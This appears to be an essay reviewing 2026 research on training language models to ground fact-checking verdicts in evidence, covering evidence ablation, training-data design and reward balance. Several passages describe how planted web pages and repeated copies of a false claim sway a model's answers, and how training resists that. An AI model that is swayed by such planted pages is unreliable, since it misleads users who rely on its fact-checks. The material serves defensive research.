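If a model's verdict depends on its evidence, the verdict should change when the evidence is removed. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for both a test and a training method called REAL.

In the test, a model reads some sentences, judges a claim and names the sentences that justify its verdict. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask the model to judge the claim again. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the model should answer "not enough information" once the relevant sentence is deleted. Models often repeat their first verdict instead and cite an irrelevant sentence, presumably because they learned the fact in training.

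REAL trains a model on each claim twice. The model has to give the right verdict and cite the evidence when all the sentences are present, and answer "not enough information" when the evidence is removed. Existing datasets often mark only some of the sentences that support a claim, so REAL used three other models to look for more. Otherwise, it might have trained the model to abstain when good evidence remained in the input.

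On FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept 56% of its accuracy after the first deletion. Standard training on claims and their evidence made this worse, raising the figure to 89%. After training with REAL, the model kept less than 1%, which is close to ideal.

That comparison favors REAL because the team left out all claims originally labeled "not enough information", so the model with standard training never saw an example of abstaining. The omission also means we don't know how well REAL handles claims that never had adequate evidence, as opposed to claims whose evidence has been deleted.

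REAL was slightly less accurate than standard training on FEVER (95.7% against 96.2%) and much less accurate on claims about the climate (74.9% against 84.5%). The climate claims come with isolated sentences from several sources, and REAL may have made the model too likely to treat the evidence as incomplete. Deng and colleagues write that REAL doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but this is true only in comparison with untrained models.

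A model that follows its evidence this closely should be less likely to deny a recent event on the basis of outdated knowledge. But it could be easier to fool with a planted page, because it has learned to set aside its own knowledge. For fact-checking, a developer should remove whole groups of pages instead of sentences. Removing the original report along with its copies should change the verdict to "unverified", while removing only the copies should leave the verdict and the model's confidence unchanged.

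### Building the training data

Training data should make it impossible to judge a page by its style. Yang and colleagues did this by using each planted passage twice, with the false answer in one version of the collection and the true answer, in otherwise identical wording, in another. They also made versions without the original evidence, where the right response was to abstain, and versions where they edited that evidence to support a different answer. The model therefore couldn't determine whether the claim was true from the number or wording of the copies, and had to find the original evidence.

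Researchers first showed a 7-billion-parameter model examples of searches that continued past copies of a false claim, then trained it with reinforcement learning. After training, eight copies changed 29% of the model's correct answers, down from 59%. The model found the original evidence in 26% of cases, up from 7%. The training was much less effective at teaching it when to abstain. It declined 38% of questions after the researchers deleted the evidence, but also 28% when the evidence was available. A Llama model trained the same way did better, declining 53% and 25% respectively.

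Pages that a developer adds must look like the rest of the search results. In an early version of their data, Zhao and colleagues could identify 90% of the added pages, without flagging any real ones, by checking for a standard date format, clean text and a short length. A model could have learned to do the same without learning what makes sources independent. The team therefore matched each added page to the date format, layout and punctuation of the pages around it, and inserted it at a random position.

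The number of added pages could also reveal the answer. Cases with conflicting sources had needed an average of 1.3 added pages, while simpler cases had needed none. The team therefore added the same number of pages to every case, using irrelevant ones where necessary. The wording of answers needed similar care, because about 81% of the answers with badly weighed evidence had used emphatic language, and a judge could have learned to penalize the tone rather than the poor weighing.

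Copies paraphrased by a language model may also be too easy to spot. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested a method that looks for new names and other specific details in each report. The method recognized most copies reworded by three language models, but few of the real news reports that derived from a shared source. Training data should therefore include real press releases and the articles journalists based on them, and people should trace each article's origins.

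The share of true claims matters as much as the retrieved pages. The table below shows the average score a model would get if it always gave the same verdict for a given type of evidence, assuming a penalty of 3 for any wrong verdict.

| Evidence | Share of claims that are true | Reward for "true" | Reward for "false" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's post, with or without copies | 50% | −1.0 | −1.0 | Unverified |
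| The same post, in a badly balanced dataset | 10% | −2.6 | 0.6 | False |
| A council's signed minutes, with no other source | 95% | 0.8 | −2.8 | True |

If developers collect mostly hoaxes, the model will learn to treat a lone post as a sign that the claim is false. With this penalty, at least a quarter of the claims in lone posts must be true so that always answering "false" loses points on average. No more than three quarters can be true, or the model will learn to believe every post. Claims from sources in a position to know should be true much more often, so that the model learns to accept a single good source. The best proportions would match those on the web, but nobody has measured them.

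True claims should also include claims about surprising events from after the model's training data ends. Otherwise, the model could learn to reject whatever it doesn't remember. The developer should put all versions of a claim in either the training data or the test data, not both, so that the model can't recall the answer during testing.

### The live web and images

None of the three teams has shown that its method works on the live web. Yang and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues' answering model never ran its own search, and Deng and colleagues supplied the sentences. On the web, rankings change, and someone who plants pages can adapt them to whatever the model has learned. The teams also trained only small models, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so the leading assistants may respond differently to the same training.

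Some evidence suggests that the training depends partly on familiar wording. When the same language model wrote the planted passages for training and testing, eight copies changed 19% of the correct answers given by Yang and colleagues' trained model. When a different language model wrote the test passages, the figure rose to 39%. That is still better than the untrained model's 61%, but a real attacker could choose any writing style. More encouragingly, switching to a different search method made little difference.

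A convincing test would give an assistant matched sets of true and false claims, both before and after training. The claims would be like those about the swimming pool but on new subjects, and the assistant would check them on the live web.

All of these experiments used only text, so there is even less evidence about images. A model that has learned to trace a quotation to a press release may not recognize that two videos show the same moment from the same camera. Training it to do so would require real photographs with true and false captions, generated pictures of events that did and didn't happen, and genuine footage from a single witness. The hidden clues would also differ from those in text. If all the fake pictures came from one generator, or only the real ones had passed through a social network's compression, the model could learn to recognize the generator or the compression without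 learning to judge whether the event happened.
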